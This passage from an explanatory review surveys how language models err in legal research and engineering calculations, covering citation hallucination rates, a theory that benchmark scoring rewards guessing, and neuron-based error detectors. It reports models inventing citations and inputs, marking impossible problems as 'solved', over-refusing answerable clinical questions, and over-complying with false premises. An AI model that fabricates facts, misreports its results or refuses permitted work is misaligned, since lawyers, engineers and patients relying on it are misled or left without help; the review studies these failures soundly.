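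GPT-4 was wrong on 58% of the questions with reference answers, GPT-3.5 on 69%, Google's PaLM 2 on 72% and Meta's Llama 2 on 88%. (Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024) gives a range of 69% to 88% because it describes an earlier version of the study without GPT-4.) These rates include many errors besides invented cases, such as saying that a court had affirmed a ruling when it had reversed it. Random guessing between those two answers would be wrong half the time.

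Across all tasks combined, the models made more errors about lower courts than about the Supreme Court. Some of the gap comes from the questions. When GPT-4 had to name the court that decided a case, it was wrong on none of the Supreme Court cases and 83.1% of the district court cases. The citation in the question revealed the level of the court, which was enough to identify the Supreme Court but left 94 district courts to choose from.

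In the task closest to the court filings, the model receives the name of a case and must give its citation. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Model | Supreme Court | Appeal courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.9 | 46.8 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.1 | 92.0 | 94.2 |
| PaLM 2 | 83.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Llama 2 | 95.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

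GPT-4 shows the opposite pattern. Without the worked examples, it was wrong on 61.0% of district court cases, so the examples made a large difference. The examples may have led it to decline more often when a case was obscure, which would lower its hallucination rate because Dahl and colleagues do not count a refusal as a hallucination. But they describe refusals as generally rare, so this explanation is uncertain.

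Comparing Supreme Court cases with each other tests the effect of obscurity better, since the questions and the court stay the same. The researchers ranked these cases by how central they are in the network of citations between cases. For every model except Llama 2, errors fell sharply among roughly the most prominent tenth. Errors were also most common for the oldest and newest cases. Stanford HAI suggests that the models do better on prominent cases because those cases come up more often in their training data. But among the appeal courts, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

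The tests also show that doubting everything does not solve the problem. Llama 2 rejected nearly all questions with a false premise, such as one about a dissent that a judge never wrote. But when given worked examples, it also denied the existence of every real case it was asked about. The other models did well when asked whether a case existed, partly because they tended to answer yes regardless of which case it was.

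All four models date from 2023 or earlier, and none could search a legal database. Their error rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the effect of obscurity is still relevant to why models fabricate.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers can now use research tools that search a database of real decisions before the model answers. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues found that leading tools of this kind still hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 58% to 88% in the earlier study, which used different questions. They may also be out of date for the products lawyers use at the end of 2026.

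Search should help most with invented cases, because a program can look up the citation and find nothing. It helps less when the case is real but does not support the argument, since someone then has to read the decision. A model makes the equivalent error in professional calculation when it retrieves a real formula and applies it to a patient the formula was not designed for.

### From judging statements to writing them

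Kalai and colleagues, who blame training that rewards guessing, explain mathematically why models produce such falsehoods. Their explanation starts with *pretraining*, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which developers then train further to answer questions helpfully.

The argument links writing a true statement to recognising one. Suppose that V is the set of valid answers to a question and E the set of plausible errors. If someone asks for a person's birthday, E contains 364 wrong dates. Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random, and the model must label each one. A base model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every answer. It counts as accepting an answer if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.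 Let *m* be the share of items it labels wrongly, and *err* the share of errors when it writes its own answers. Then

err ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

The model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead to errors in its writing:

- It can accept errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that accepts 10% of the possible errors will write one of them more than 10% of the time.
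- It can reject valid statements. The model then gives those statements too little probability, and most of the missing probability has to go to errors.

The factor of 2 appears because each kind of item makes up half the test. The term |V|/|E| is tiny when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with citations, where almost any volume and page number could look plausible. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the answers it accepts and their share of the real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

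This means a base model will write falsehoods wherever it can't tell true statements from false ones, even if its training text contains no errors.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by memorising them. Birthdays are an example. If *N* is the number of training examples and *s* the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data, then with at least 99% probability

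err ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The idea goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many of the birds in a survey belong to species seen only once, the survey probably missed many other species. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training data, the model will probably be asked about many birthdays that it has never seen.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that gets at least 20% of birthdays wrong because 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data. The 20% figure holds only for very large samples. If δ is zero, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 19% with a billion training examples, but only about 8% with a million.

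The theory fits the Stanford finding about prominence, because textbooks and later judgments repeat a famous case many times, while an ordinary district court decision may appear in only a few documents. However, the Stanford researchers did not count how often each case appears in the training data, so they did not test the bound. Citations are also less arbitrary than birthdays, because volume numbers rise over time and the name of the series indicates the level of the court. A model can learn these patterns without learning the page number, which may be why its false citations look convincing.

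### The value of a guess

A base model's errors need not persist after further training, because developers could train it to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues think this often fails because tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model is 30% confident in a citation. Under that scoring, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should guess. The same is true at 1% confidence. If a wrong answer instead costs one point, the guess is worth

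0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4

and "I don't know" is the better answer. In general, if an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, guessing pays only when the model is more than *t* confident.

| Points lost for an error | Confidence needed for a guess to pay | Average score of a guess at 30% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | Above 20% | 0.125 |
| 1 | Above 50% | −0.40 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −1.80 |
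| 9 | Above 90% | −6.00 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in each question, so that the penalty for an error is explicit. (They print the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.) Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

A lawyer's incentives more closely resemble those in the bottom row of the table. Leaving out a doubtful citation slightly weakens an argument, but including an invented one can lead to a fine. A model that has learned to maximise its score on ordinary benchmarks has therefore learned the wrong strategy for writing a legal brief.

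### Is guessing the shared cause?

The theory explains some failures in professional calculation as well as it explains made-up citations. The coefficients of a rarely used clinical score and the poverty level for a particular tax year are as arbitrary as a page number. A model that has seen such a number once, or never, may make up a plausible one. Models also make up missing facts about a case. For example, they have reported medical findings from an image that nobody had sent.

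But Kalai and colleagues do not claim that every error has this origin. They list several others:

- *Poor models.* The model may be unable to represent a pattern, or may not have learned it well. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3. The related model DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, spelled out the word and counted one.
- *Hard computation.* No model can quickly solve a problem that is too hard for any computer, such as breaking a strong code.
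- *Unfamiliar questions.* A question may differ too much from anything in the training data.
- *Errors in the training data.* The model may simply repeat them.

Multiplication errors belong with the letter-counting errors. The answer follows a strict rule, so a model that gets it wrong has failed to apply that rule, and it can improve without seeing that particular problem more often. Kalai and colleagues say that search may not help with miscalculations of this kind. Their inequality applies to all these errors, even though the errors have several causes.

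Scoring that penalised wrong answers would also probably help more with invented citations than with tax calculations. A model might admit that it did not know a citation, and the lawyer could look it up. The penalty would be less likely to stop a model from using the ordinary tax brackets in place of the official table, because the model may be very confident in the result, and answering "I don't know" would not give the taxpayer the right figure. Penalties help only if a model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy, and the Stanford researchers found all four of their models overconfident about legal questions.

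Rewarded guessing probably doesn't explain all fabrication either. The small model that Li and Liu fine-tuned on financial writing probably learned to invent amounts by imitating its training examples, which can happen without a test that gives points for guesses.

Some researchers object that hallucination is inevitable, so better scoring could not eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is inevitable only for base models. A system that answered from a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. They are right, but such a system would be of little use to a lawyer with a new legal question. The clinical tests suggest that preventing a model from inventing things can make it much less useful, because the strong warning against guessing made Llama 4 Maverick decline questions that could be answered from the patient's notes.

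One could also object that public benchmarks do not force anyone to train a model badly. OpenAI, where three of the four authors work, can choose its own training rewards. Kalai and colleagues answer that a model that admits uncertainty will look worse on the leaderboards developers care about. That is plausible, but their paper proves bounds and surveys benchmarks without training a model under the new scoring. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, one with a penalty for errors and one without, and count invented citations, invented inputs and wrong sums separately. If guessing were the shared cause, the penalty would sharply reduce all three, and not just because the model refused to answer.

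## Engineering calculations

Solving a textbook engineering problem is mostly arithmetic, unlike finding a court citation, because the problem includes most of the facts and the formulas are in standard handbooks. In engineering design, however, the engineer has to decide what loads a structure will carry before anyone can calculate the stress in it.

### Three mistakes on one beam

A *simply supported* beam rests on a support at each end. Suppose that one is 6 metres long, 300 millimetres wide and 600 millimetres deep, and carries 10 kilonewtons (kN) on every metre, about the weight of a tonne. The load bends the beam most in the middle, where the bending moment is

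M = wL²/8 = 10 × 6² ÷ 8 = 45 kN·m

The stress is this moment divided by the section modulus, which depends on the shape of the cross-section:

S = bh²/6 = 300 × 600² ÷ 6 = 18,000,000 mm³

σ = M/S = 45,000,000 N·mm ÷ 18,000,000 mm³ = 2.5 N/mm², or 2.5 megapascals (MPa)

Design codes require engineers to multiply the expected load by a safety factor. The European code EN 1990 recommends 1.5 for loads that vary, such as people and furniture, and 1.35 for permanent ones, such as walls. If the 10 kN per metre is a varying load, the engineer has to design for 15 kN per metre, which gives a stress of 3.75 MPa, ignoring the beam's own weight. The table shows what a model would get if it made only one mistake.

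| Mistake | Design load | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 × 10 = 15 kN/m | 3.75 MPa |
| Unit slip: multiplying by 1,000 instead of 1,000,000 to turn kN·m into N·mm | 15 kN/m | 0.00375 MPa |
| Safety factor for permanent loads | 1.35 × 10 = 13.5 kN/m | 3.38 MPa |
| Extra 2 kN/m for office equipment that the question never mentions | 1.5 × 12 = 18 kN/m | 4.5 MPa |

The unit slip is an execution error that makes the stress a thousand times too small, which any engineer should notice. The wrong safety factor is a rule-selection error, and it is harder to spot because 3.38 MPa looks as plausible as 3.75 MPa. The office equipment is a false input, and a fabrication if the model presents it as part of the problem. A calculator would not correct either of the last two mistakes.

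But engineers have to assume some loads. If this beam is concrete, it weighs about 4.5 kN per metre, and a design that ignored this weight because the question didn't mention it would be unsafe. Engineers also can't measure some loads in advance, such as the furniture in an office that hasn't been built, whereas a doctor can usually weigh a patient. They take such loads from a code or from experience, and say so. A model that does the same is making an assumption that a reader can check and replace.

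In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, a 2026 paper, a group of AI agents received a picture of an L-shaped bracket, decided that it held up a shelf at home, and chose 200 newtons (the weight of about 20 kilograms) as a typical load. The output labels this load as inferred.

Language models also make unit errors outside invented examples. The blog post *ChatGPT and beam bending* (2023) describes how ChatGPT chose the correct formula for the sag of a steel beam but mixed feet with inches and thousands of pounds with pounds, and got the arithmetic wrong.

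### Textbook problems and design tasks

*EngTrace* uses 150 templates to generate textbook-style problems in five branches of engineering. Eleven models answered them without tools and scored between 81% (gpt-oss-20b) and 99% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The table gives the main fault that most of the experts found in each of the 137 wrong answers they read.

| Main fault | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Calculation | 87 |
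| Formula or principle | 23 |
| Setup or assumption | 13 |
| Sign or direction | 4 |
| Hallucination | 3 |
| Units | 0 |
| None (the experts found no error) | 7 |

All three hallucinations came from gpt-oss-20b, the weakest model. The experts gave each wrong answer the most fundamental label that applied and ranked calculation errors last, so an answer with both a wrong formula and a calculation error counts as a wrong formula. This rule therefore can't have inflated the number of calculation errors at the expense of the other categories.

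The count of zero unit errors is less reassuring because the scoring program accepted final numbers that differed from the reference by a common conversion factor, such as 1,000 for metres and millimetres. The program would have marked some unit errors as correct, and the experts read only the answers it marked as wrong.

Access to a Python interpreter did not improve GPT-5.4 mini's score, which was 86.2% without it and 85.9% with it, even though calculation was the main fault in 29 of the model's 39 wrong answers. Letting the model reason before answering raised its score on the same problems to 96.4%. The model could choose whether to use Python, so the experiment measures the effect of offering it, not of requiring it.

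Design tasks produce a very different mix of errors. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) introduces a benchmark that asks models to design something to a set of requirements. The researchers labelled the failures of o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by hand, and pure calculation errors made up at most 9%. Others included missing engineering knowledge and broken constraints. Some of the difference may come from the settings, since o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason at length, while GPT-5.4 mini answered the *EngTrace* problems without doing so. But the nature of the task probably matters more, because textbook problems come with the design decisions already made.

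### Checking the units

Physical units allow a check that needs no reference answer. Both sides of an equation must have the same dimensions, such as length or force per area. If a model divides the load on the beam by the section modulus instead of dividing the moment, the result does not have the dimensions of stress, and a program that tracks units can report the error. The program would also have prevented the unit slip in the beam table by doing the conversion itself. It would not have detected the other two mistakes, because safety factors have no units and the invented load has the right ones.

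*AI Buckingham* (2026) measures the effect of a check like this. Three small OpenAI models had to find physical laws in terms of dimensionless quantities, combinations whose units cancel out. A checker looked up the units of each quantity, and the model could revise its answer if it had assigned the wrong ones. Revision raised the success rate by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 15 for GPT-4.1 mini and 2 for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini, the newest model, gained little because it made only isolated mistakes with units. In one set of problems, the models assigned all the units correctly, but six attempts failed because of the checker's own corrections and the records it cited.

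Checking units helps less in the other professions. In the Cockcroft–Gault formula for kidney function, the units don't balance because the constants include an unstated conversion. A tax return is in dollars throughout, so checking units can't catch a penalty subtracted on the wrong line. It also can't catch thousands of dollars mistaken for millions, since both have the same dimension. Some engineering formulas have the same problem as the kidney formula. The American concrete code estimates the stress at which concrete cracks as 7.5 times the square root of its strength, which works only in pounds per square inch.

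Models are also less likely to notice small errors than large ones when they check a calculation. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test on medical physics, GPT-6 Luna detected 93% of planted errors that changed the result by more than 20%, but 64% of those that changed it by less than 5%. (Only 22 errors were that small.)

### Checking with a simulator

Engineers often test a design with a *finite-element* program, which divides a structure into small pieces and solves the equations of mechanics for all of them. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) compared a model's own answers with those it got from such a program. Llama-3.3 70B had to find the forces at a beam's two supports and attempted each problem 500 times.

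The model was right 87.1% of the time on average when a simply supported beam carried a single load at one point. It did much worse when part of the beam stuck out beyond a support. If a 10-metre beam has supports at its left end and in the middle, and a 10 kN load hangs from its right end, the middle support pushes up with 20 kN and the left support has to hold the beam down with 10 kN. In one version with such an overhang and an additional load along the whole beam, the model was right less than 10% of the time.

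Some of the model's mistakes weren't arithmetic. In one answer, it assumed that two supports shared a load equally, although the load sat directly on one of them, which therefore carried all of it. When the model wrote code for the simulator, it was right more than 99% of the time. The simulator applies the laws of mechanics as well as doing the arithmetic, so this gain doesn't show how much of the problem was arithmetic. Liu and colleagues also found that the main reason for the improvement was the worked examples in the prompt. Newer models need less help with such problems. Four of the eleven tested in *EngTrace* got every structural analysis problem right without tools.

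A model can also use a simulator to correct its design. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V4 chose the dimensions of beams, trusses and frames. A finite-element simulator calculated the stresses and deflections, and a second program compared them with limits, such as a maximum deflection of 1/250 of the span for a simply supported beam. If the design broke a limit, the model received a list of the violations and tried again, up to ten times. Luo and colleagues had first tested the simulator on standard problems, including a beam with the same moment and stress as the one above (45 kN·m and 2.5 MPa).

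Over 44 cases, the loop raised the share of designs within the limits from 56.8% to 98.6%. Without it, every truss and frame failed while all the single-span beams passed, so the 56.8% depends heavily on which structures the researchers included. In an ablation on nine cases, compliance fell from 100% to 71.1% without the repairs, which supports the idea that they matter. But the program that listed the violations also judged the final designs, so the model was correcting its work against the same checks used to grade it. An independent engineer might have found faults that the program does not look for.

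The loop also keeps the load fixed while it adjusts the design. If the model had misread 10 kN per metre as 12, the simulator would have confirmed that the beam could carry 12. Luo and colleagues address this by showing the user the dimensions, supports and loads before the calculation starts. Their experiments did not test whether people notice mistakes at this point, because a script supplied the user's replies.

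Some models can't set up the simulation. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 failed every benchmark problem when it wrote input for two commercial programs, SAP2000 and ETABS. Many of those files would not load, so the failure was obvious. In another program, GPT-5.2 left out points needed to connect the structure. Chemical engineering has similar problems. In *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations*, Liang and Groll (2026) connected a model to a commercial process simulator and still report oversimplification and calculation errors.

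### Problems that have no answer

Some engineering questions describe something that can't exist, such as a beam that stands under more than its collapse load. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models without tools on 30 such problems. Each problem had a valid version that differed in one fact. The models had to end their answers with "solved" or "cannot solve" and weren't told that a problem might be faulty. The table compares five models, using a separate set of 25 valid problems of the same kinds.

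| Model | Valid problems solved (of 25) | Impossible problems rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 solved fewer valid problems than Claude Opus 4.8 but rejected four times as many impossible ones, so skill at calculation does not fully explain how well a model detects false premises.

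One problem concerns a beam lying on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. The loads make the left end rise by 3.49 millimetres, but the problem includes a gauge reading that shows it sank by 2.84 millimetres. GPT-6 Astra rejected the problem. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down, and Claude Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the reading.

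Claude Fable 5.1 was typical of the newer models that failed. It, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together missed 12 of 90 impossible problems, and in 11 of those answers the model stated the flaw and solved a corrected version. An engineer who read the answer would probably see the warning, but software that read only the status would not. Claude made the same kind of mistake when it diagnosed melanoma while writing that there was no image. (AI raters, not engineers, classified these answers.)

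Yang and Wang later replaced the answer option "cannot solve" with "flawed" for four Claude models and asked them to name the defect. Claude Opus 5 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, compared with 12 under the old format. The size of this gain is uncertain because Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 in earlier runs with the old format. The other three models solved fewer valid problems under the new format, but Opus 5 did not.

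### Failures in practice

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which a language model's calculation made a professionally engineered structure or product fail, or led a firm to withdraw a design. This is weak evidence that no such case has occurred, because a firm that found such an error before construction would have little reason to publish it.

The closest case is a do-it-yourself project described in *A Forensic Analysis of LLM Math Errors* (Kiers, 2026). Kiers used ChatGPT for the structural calculations for a climbing course he built for his son's birthday in May 2023, and the steel poles bent almost immediately. He is a software engineer with no training in structures, and he writes that he dismissed the correct answers as hallucinations. Nobody seems to have verified his account independently.

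The AI Incident Database lists one incident under engineers as users of AI, and it does not concern a calculation. An engineer gave expert evidence for the manufacturer 3M in a lawsuit over a factory explosion that killed three people. According to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, the plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT produced more than 80% of his report, and in one prompt he asked it to show that 3M was "0% at fault". His lawyer says he used ChatGPT for formatting, structuring and drafting, but formed his own opinions.

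Guidance from Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers lists arithmetic mistakes, invented formulas and code clauses, and misapplied units among the risks of using language models. ChatGPT generated the list and the institution then checked it, so it is not a record of errors that engineers have reported.

Conventional software has caused documented problems. IStructE's *What we’re learning from CROSS*, about a voluntary scheme for reporting safety concerns, describes a concrete slab that had less than half the reinforcement it needed and cracked after construction. Nobody had checked the computer model or done basic hand calculations. CROSS (2026) also reported incorrect data for a steel section in an analysis program's database. This error would affect a language model using the program as much as it would affect an engineer.

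Engineers remain responsible for work they do with AI. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026) finds that American professional bodies agree that a qualified person must review the output, but that there is no single binding method of review. Insurers have begun to examine how design firms use AI, and may ask for evidence of how the firms check the results.

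## Tests that compare domains within the same model

Most of the tests so far cover one profession each, and their failure rates are hard to compare because they use different models, tools and marking. The paired test of GPT-5 covered both diagnosis codes and sentencing levels, but neither task involved much arithmetic. A few other studies give the same models tasks from several fields and either compare the scores or look for a common sign of error inside the model.

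### Everyday calculations in seven fields

*The ORCA Benchmark*, by Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, tested five chatbots on 500 everyday calculation tasks in October 2025, using the ordinary chat interfaces. Each task corresponds to a calculator on the website of Omni Calculator, which employs most of the authors, and that calculator's output was taken as the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

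| Field (number of questions) | ChatGPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and conversions (147) | 66.7 | 83.0 | 59.9 | 76.9 | 74.1 |
| Statistics and probability (31) | 61.3 | 80.6 | 64.5 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| Finance and economics (43) | 44.2 | 76.7 | 41.9 | 76.7 | 48.8 |
| Engineering and construction (27) | 51.9 | 74.1 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 44.4 |
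| Health and sports (67) | 44.8 | 46.3 | 50.7 | 55.2 | 47.8 |
| Biology and chemistry (57) | 40.4 | 50.9 | 40.4 | 61.4 | 10.5 |
| Physics (128) | 34.4 | 43.0 | 26.6 | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| All fields (500) | 49.4 | 63.0 | 45.2 | 62.8 | 52.0 |

(DeepSeek's scores by field add up to 240 correct answers, or 48.0%, which doesn't match its overall score.)

If one defect caused most of the failures in every field, a model with less of that defect should do better in all of them. Gemini beat ChatGPT by 32.5 percentage points in finance but by only 1.5 in health, so whatever helped it in finance did little for health. This is only weak evidence against a shared cause, because the finance comparison used 43 questions and the models differ in many ways.

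Herambourg and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type. The table gives the five main types, each with a published example.

| Type of error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision or rounding | 34.7% | Gemini gave a body mass index of 31.8 instead of 31.9 |
| Calculation | 33.4% | ChatGPT gave a savings balance of $53,908.65 instead of $53,892.27 |
| Method or formula | 13.4% | DeepSeek used the wrong formula for the area of a six-pointed star |
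| Wrong assumption | 11.8% | DeepSeek assumed that a six-week-old puppy has a quarter of its adult weight |
| Wrong parameter | 4.7% | Claude applied a current of 5 milliamps to each of seven lights instead of the whole circuit |

Only 0.1% of the errors, about one of more than 1,100 wrong answers, were hallucinations, defined as invented data, constants or references. That definition may be too narrow, since DeepSeek's rule about puppies would be a fabrication if it had no source and the model stated it as fact. But even if every wrong assumption and wrong formula counted as an invention, about three quarters of the errors would be of other kinds. The questions also supply nearly all the inputs, so a model has less occasion to invent one than it would with an incomplete medical record.

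Some of the other labels are doubtful too. In one question, a 35-year-old has saved $40,000, adds $500 a month until the age of 67, and earns 7% a year, compounded annually. The expected answer is $1,009,919.76, and Grok gave $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues point to a slip in an intermediate result, $348,659 instead of $348,610.83. That is a difference of $48, while the two answers differ by more than $46,000. Grok's answer is exactly what one gets by adding each year's $6,000 at the start of the year:

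40,000 × 1.07³² + 6,000 × (1.07³² − 1) ÷ 0.07 × 1.07 = 1,056,211.38

The expected answer leaves out the last factor of 1.07 because it is calculated with the money added at the end of the year, but the question doesn't specify when the money is added. Grok's final answer is correct to the cent under a different convention, and a calculator would not have changed it.

The marking was also strict, since an answer had to match Omni's displayed result after rounding. A body mass index of 31.8 would have passed under MedCalc-Bench's 5% tolerance. Counting the rounding errors as correct would raise Gemini's score from 63.0% to about 74% and Grok's from 62.8% to about 77%.

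ORCA's main gap is that it reports error types for each chatbot but not for each field. All five chatbots did much worse in physics than in mathematics, for example, but the published results don't show whether this was because they recalled the wrong formulas or because physics needed more difficult arithmetic. The benchmark also has no legal questions.

### What shared failures can show

ORCA also reports how closely the chatbots' failures overlapped. Herambourg and colleagues scored every answer 1 or 0 and calculated the correlation between each pair of chatbots. A correlation of 1 would mean that two chatbots succeeded and failed on exactly the same questions, and a correlation of 0 would mean that their results were unrelated. The lowest correlation was 0.38, between ChatGPT and Gemini, and the highest was 0.65, between Claude and DeepSeek.

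Even a correlation of 0.38 means many shared failures. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the failure rates of two chatbots and *r* is the correlation, the share of questions that both get wrong is

*q*₁*q*₂ + *r*√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)*q*₂(1 − *q*₂))

The share of questions that ChatGPT and Gemini both fail is 0.506 × 0.370 + 0.38 × 0.241 = 0.279, or about 140 questions. If their failures were unrelated, they would both fail about 94.

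But a mixture of easy and hard questions can produce such correlations by itself. Suppose every chatbot gets 90% of the easy half of a test right and 20% of the hard half, with its errors within each half falling at random. The correlation between two chatbots' results over the whole test is then 0.49, in the middle of the range that ORCA found. The hard half could contain physics questions with obscure formulas and savings questions with long multiplications. The chatbots would fail on both kinds together, although the failures would have different causes and need different remedies.

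For ChatGPT and Gemini, the differences between fields in the table account for only about 0.09 of the 0.38 overlap. Most of the overlap therefore comes from some questions being harder than others in the same field, perhaps because they have more steps.

Scores on whole tests also tend to be correlated. For instance, Gemini and Grok both beat ChatGPT in all seven fields. Researchers can summarise this kind of pattern with a *general ability factor*, a single number for each model that predicts how well it does on many tests. A general factor can exist even when the faults are unrelated, so finding one doesn't show that low general ability is the shared cause of the failures.

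Suppose one test depends only on recalling kidney formulas and another only on finding figures in company accounts. Three successive models recall the right formula 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and find the right figures 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. The scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated because each new model improves by 20 points on both. Yet supplying the formula would fix every failure on the first test and none on the second. A general factor describes differences between models, so it doesn't show whether one model's failures at different tasks share a cause.

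Chatbots with nearly the same score can make different mixes of errors. Gemini and Grok answered 315 and 314 questions correctly, and each made about 54 calculation errors, but Grok made about 73 rounding errors and Gemini about 54. Gemini also had the highest shares of formula errors (17.8%) and wrong assumptions (15.7%) of the five chatbots.

### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Looking inside a single model should be a more direct way to find a shared cause. Vaddi and Vaddi, who concluded that hallucination has no universal neural signature, used a method that Gao and colleagues had introduced. In each layer of a model, every neuron calculates a number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the layer's output. Vaddi and Vaddi score a neuron's contribution as

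activation × length of the neuron's vector

A neuron therefore gets a high score if it is very active and its vector is long. Gao and colleagues also divide by the length of the layer's whole output, so the score measures the neuron's contribution relative to the rest of the layer. Vaddi and Vaddi's formula omits this step, so their scores could rise just because a task makes the whole layer more active.

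The next step is to train a detector that predicts from these scores whether the model's answer is wrong. The detector gives each neuron a weight, but training penalises nonzero weights, so only a small fraction of the neurons, the "hallucination neurons", end up with a nonzero weight.

Vaddi and Vaddi gave five models 1,000 questions in each of six fields. For each model, they trained one detector per field and tested it on all six, giving 36 combinations per model and 180 in total. They measured success by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score right answers higher than wrong ones.

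The table gives the average over the five models. Each row is a detector, listed with the format of the answers it was trained on, and each column is the field it was tested on.

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (free text) | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal holdings (five options) | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
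| Tone of financial text (three labels) | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| School science (four options) | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral judgments (two labels) | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| Security flaws in code (two labels) | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The detectors' average score is 0.783 when they are tested in their own field and 0.563 when they are tested in another. The gap appears in all five models. Without code, the field where detectors barely worked, the averages are 0.823 and 0.590, so code does not explain the gap.

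Vaddi and Vaddi infer separate mechanisms because a detector for a universal mechanism would work in every domain. They also cite combinations of training and test domains with an AUROC far below 0.5. In the small model Nemotron-Mini-4B, the detector trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so the activity that predicted wrong answers about code tended to predict right answers about morality. They think this suggests conflicting pathways in the model.

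The answer format changes along with the field, so either could affect transfer. Transfer is best between law and science, the only two fields with multiple-choice questions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both involve structured logical reasoning, but the shared format explains it equally well. Format can't fully explain the results, though, because transfer between moral judgments and code is close to chance even though both use two labels.

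A change of task can also explain the results below 0.5. Suppose a model answers "yes" too often when asked whether code has a security flaw, so that most of its wrong answers are "yes". A detector trained on these answers may learn only to recognise a "yes". If the model's "yes" answers to moral questions are usually right, the detector will then tend to mark right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right, even if the mechanisms behind the two kinds of error don't conflict.

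Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found a similar reversal in a simpler experiment in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained detectors on true and false sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences with "not". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the detectors got the negated sentences almost entirely backwards, with an AUROC near 0, but in the middle layers they worked well. The early detectors had apparently learned a feature of the wording rather than whether the sentence was true.

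Vaddi and Vaddi's own checks give further reasons for doubt:

- *The choice of neurons is unstable.* When they retrained detectors for the same field with different random seeds, the sets of neurons overlapped only about as much as two sets of 100 with 64 in common.
- *The prompt changes the neurons.* For the model Phi-3.5-mini on trivia questions, the method selected 71 neurons when the model answered directly and 171 when it reasoned step by step.
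- *The neurons do not seem to cause the errors.* When they switched off the selected neurons in three models, the share of wrong answers changed by only 0.19 percentage points.

The third result matters most here. If the neurons accompany errors without causing them, finding different neurons in different fields doesn't show that the errors have different causes.

Gao and colleagues did find an effect when they manipulated such neurons, but they measured a different behaviour, which they call "over-compliance". Amplifying the neurons generally made models more likely to accept false premises, adopt misleading information from the prompt, abandon correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. Over-compliance could be a shared cause of some fabrications, such as when a model makes up a missing weight because the user asked for a dose. However, none of these experiments involved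 a professional calculation.

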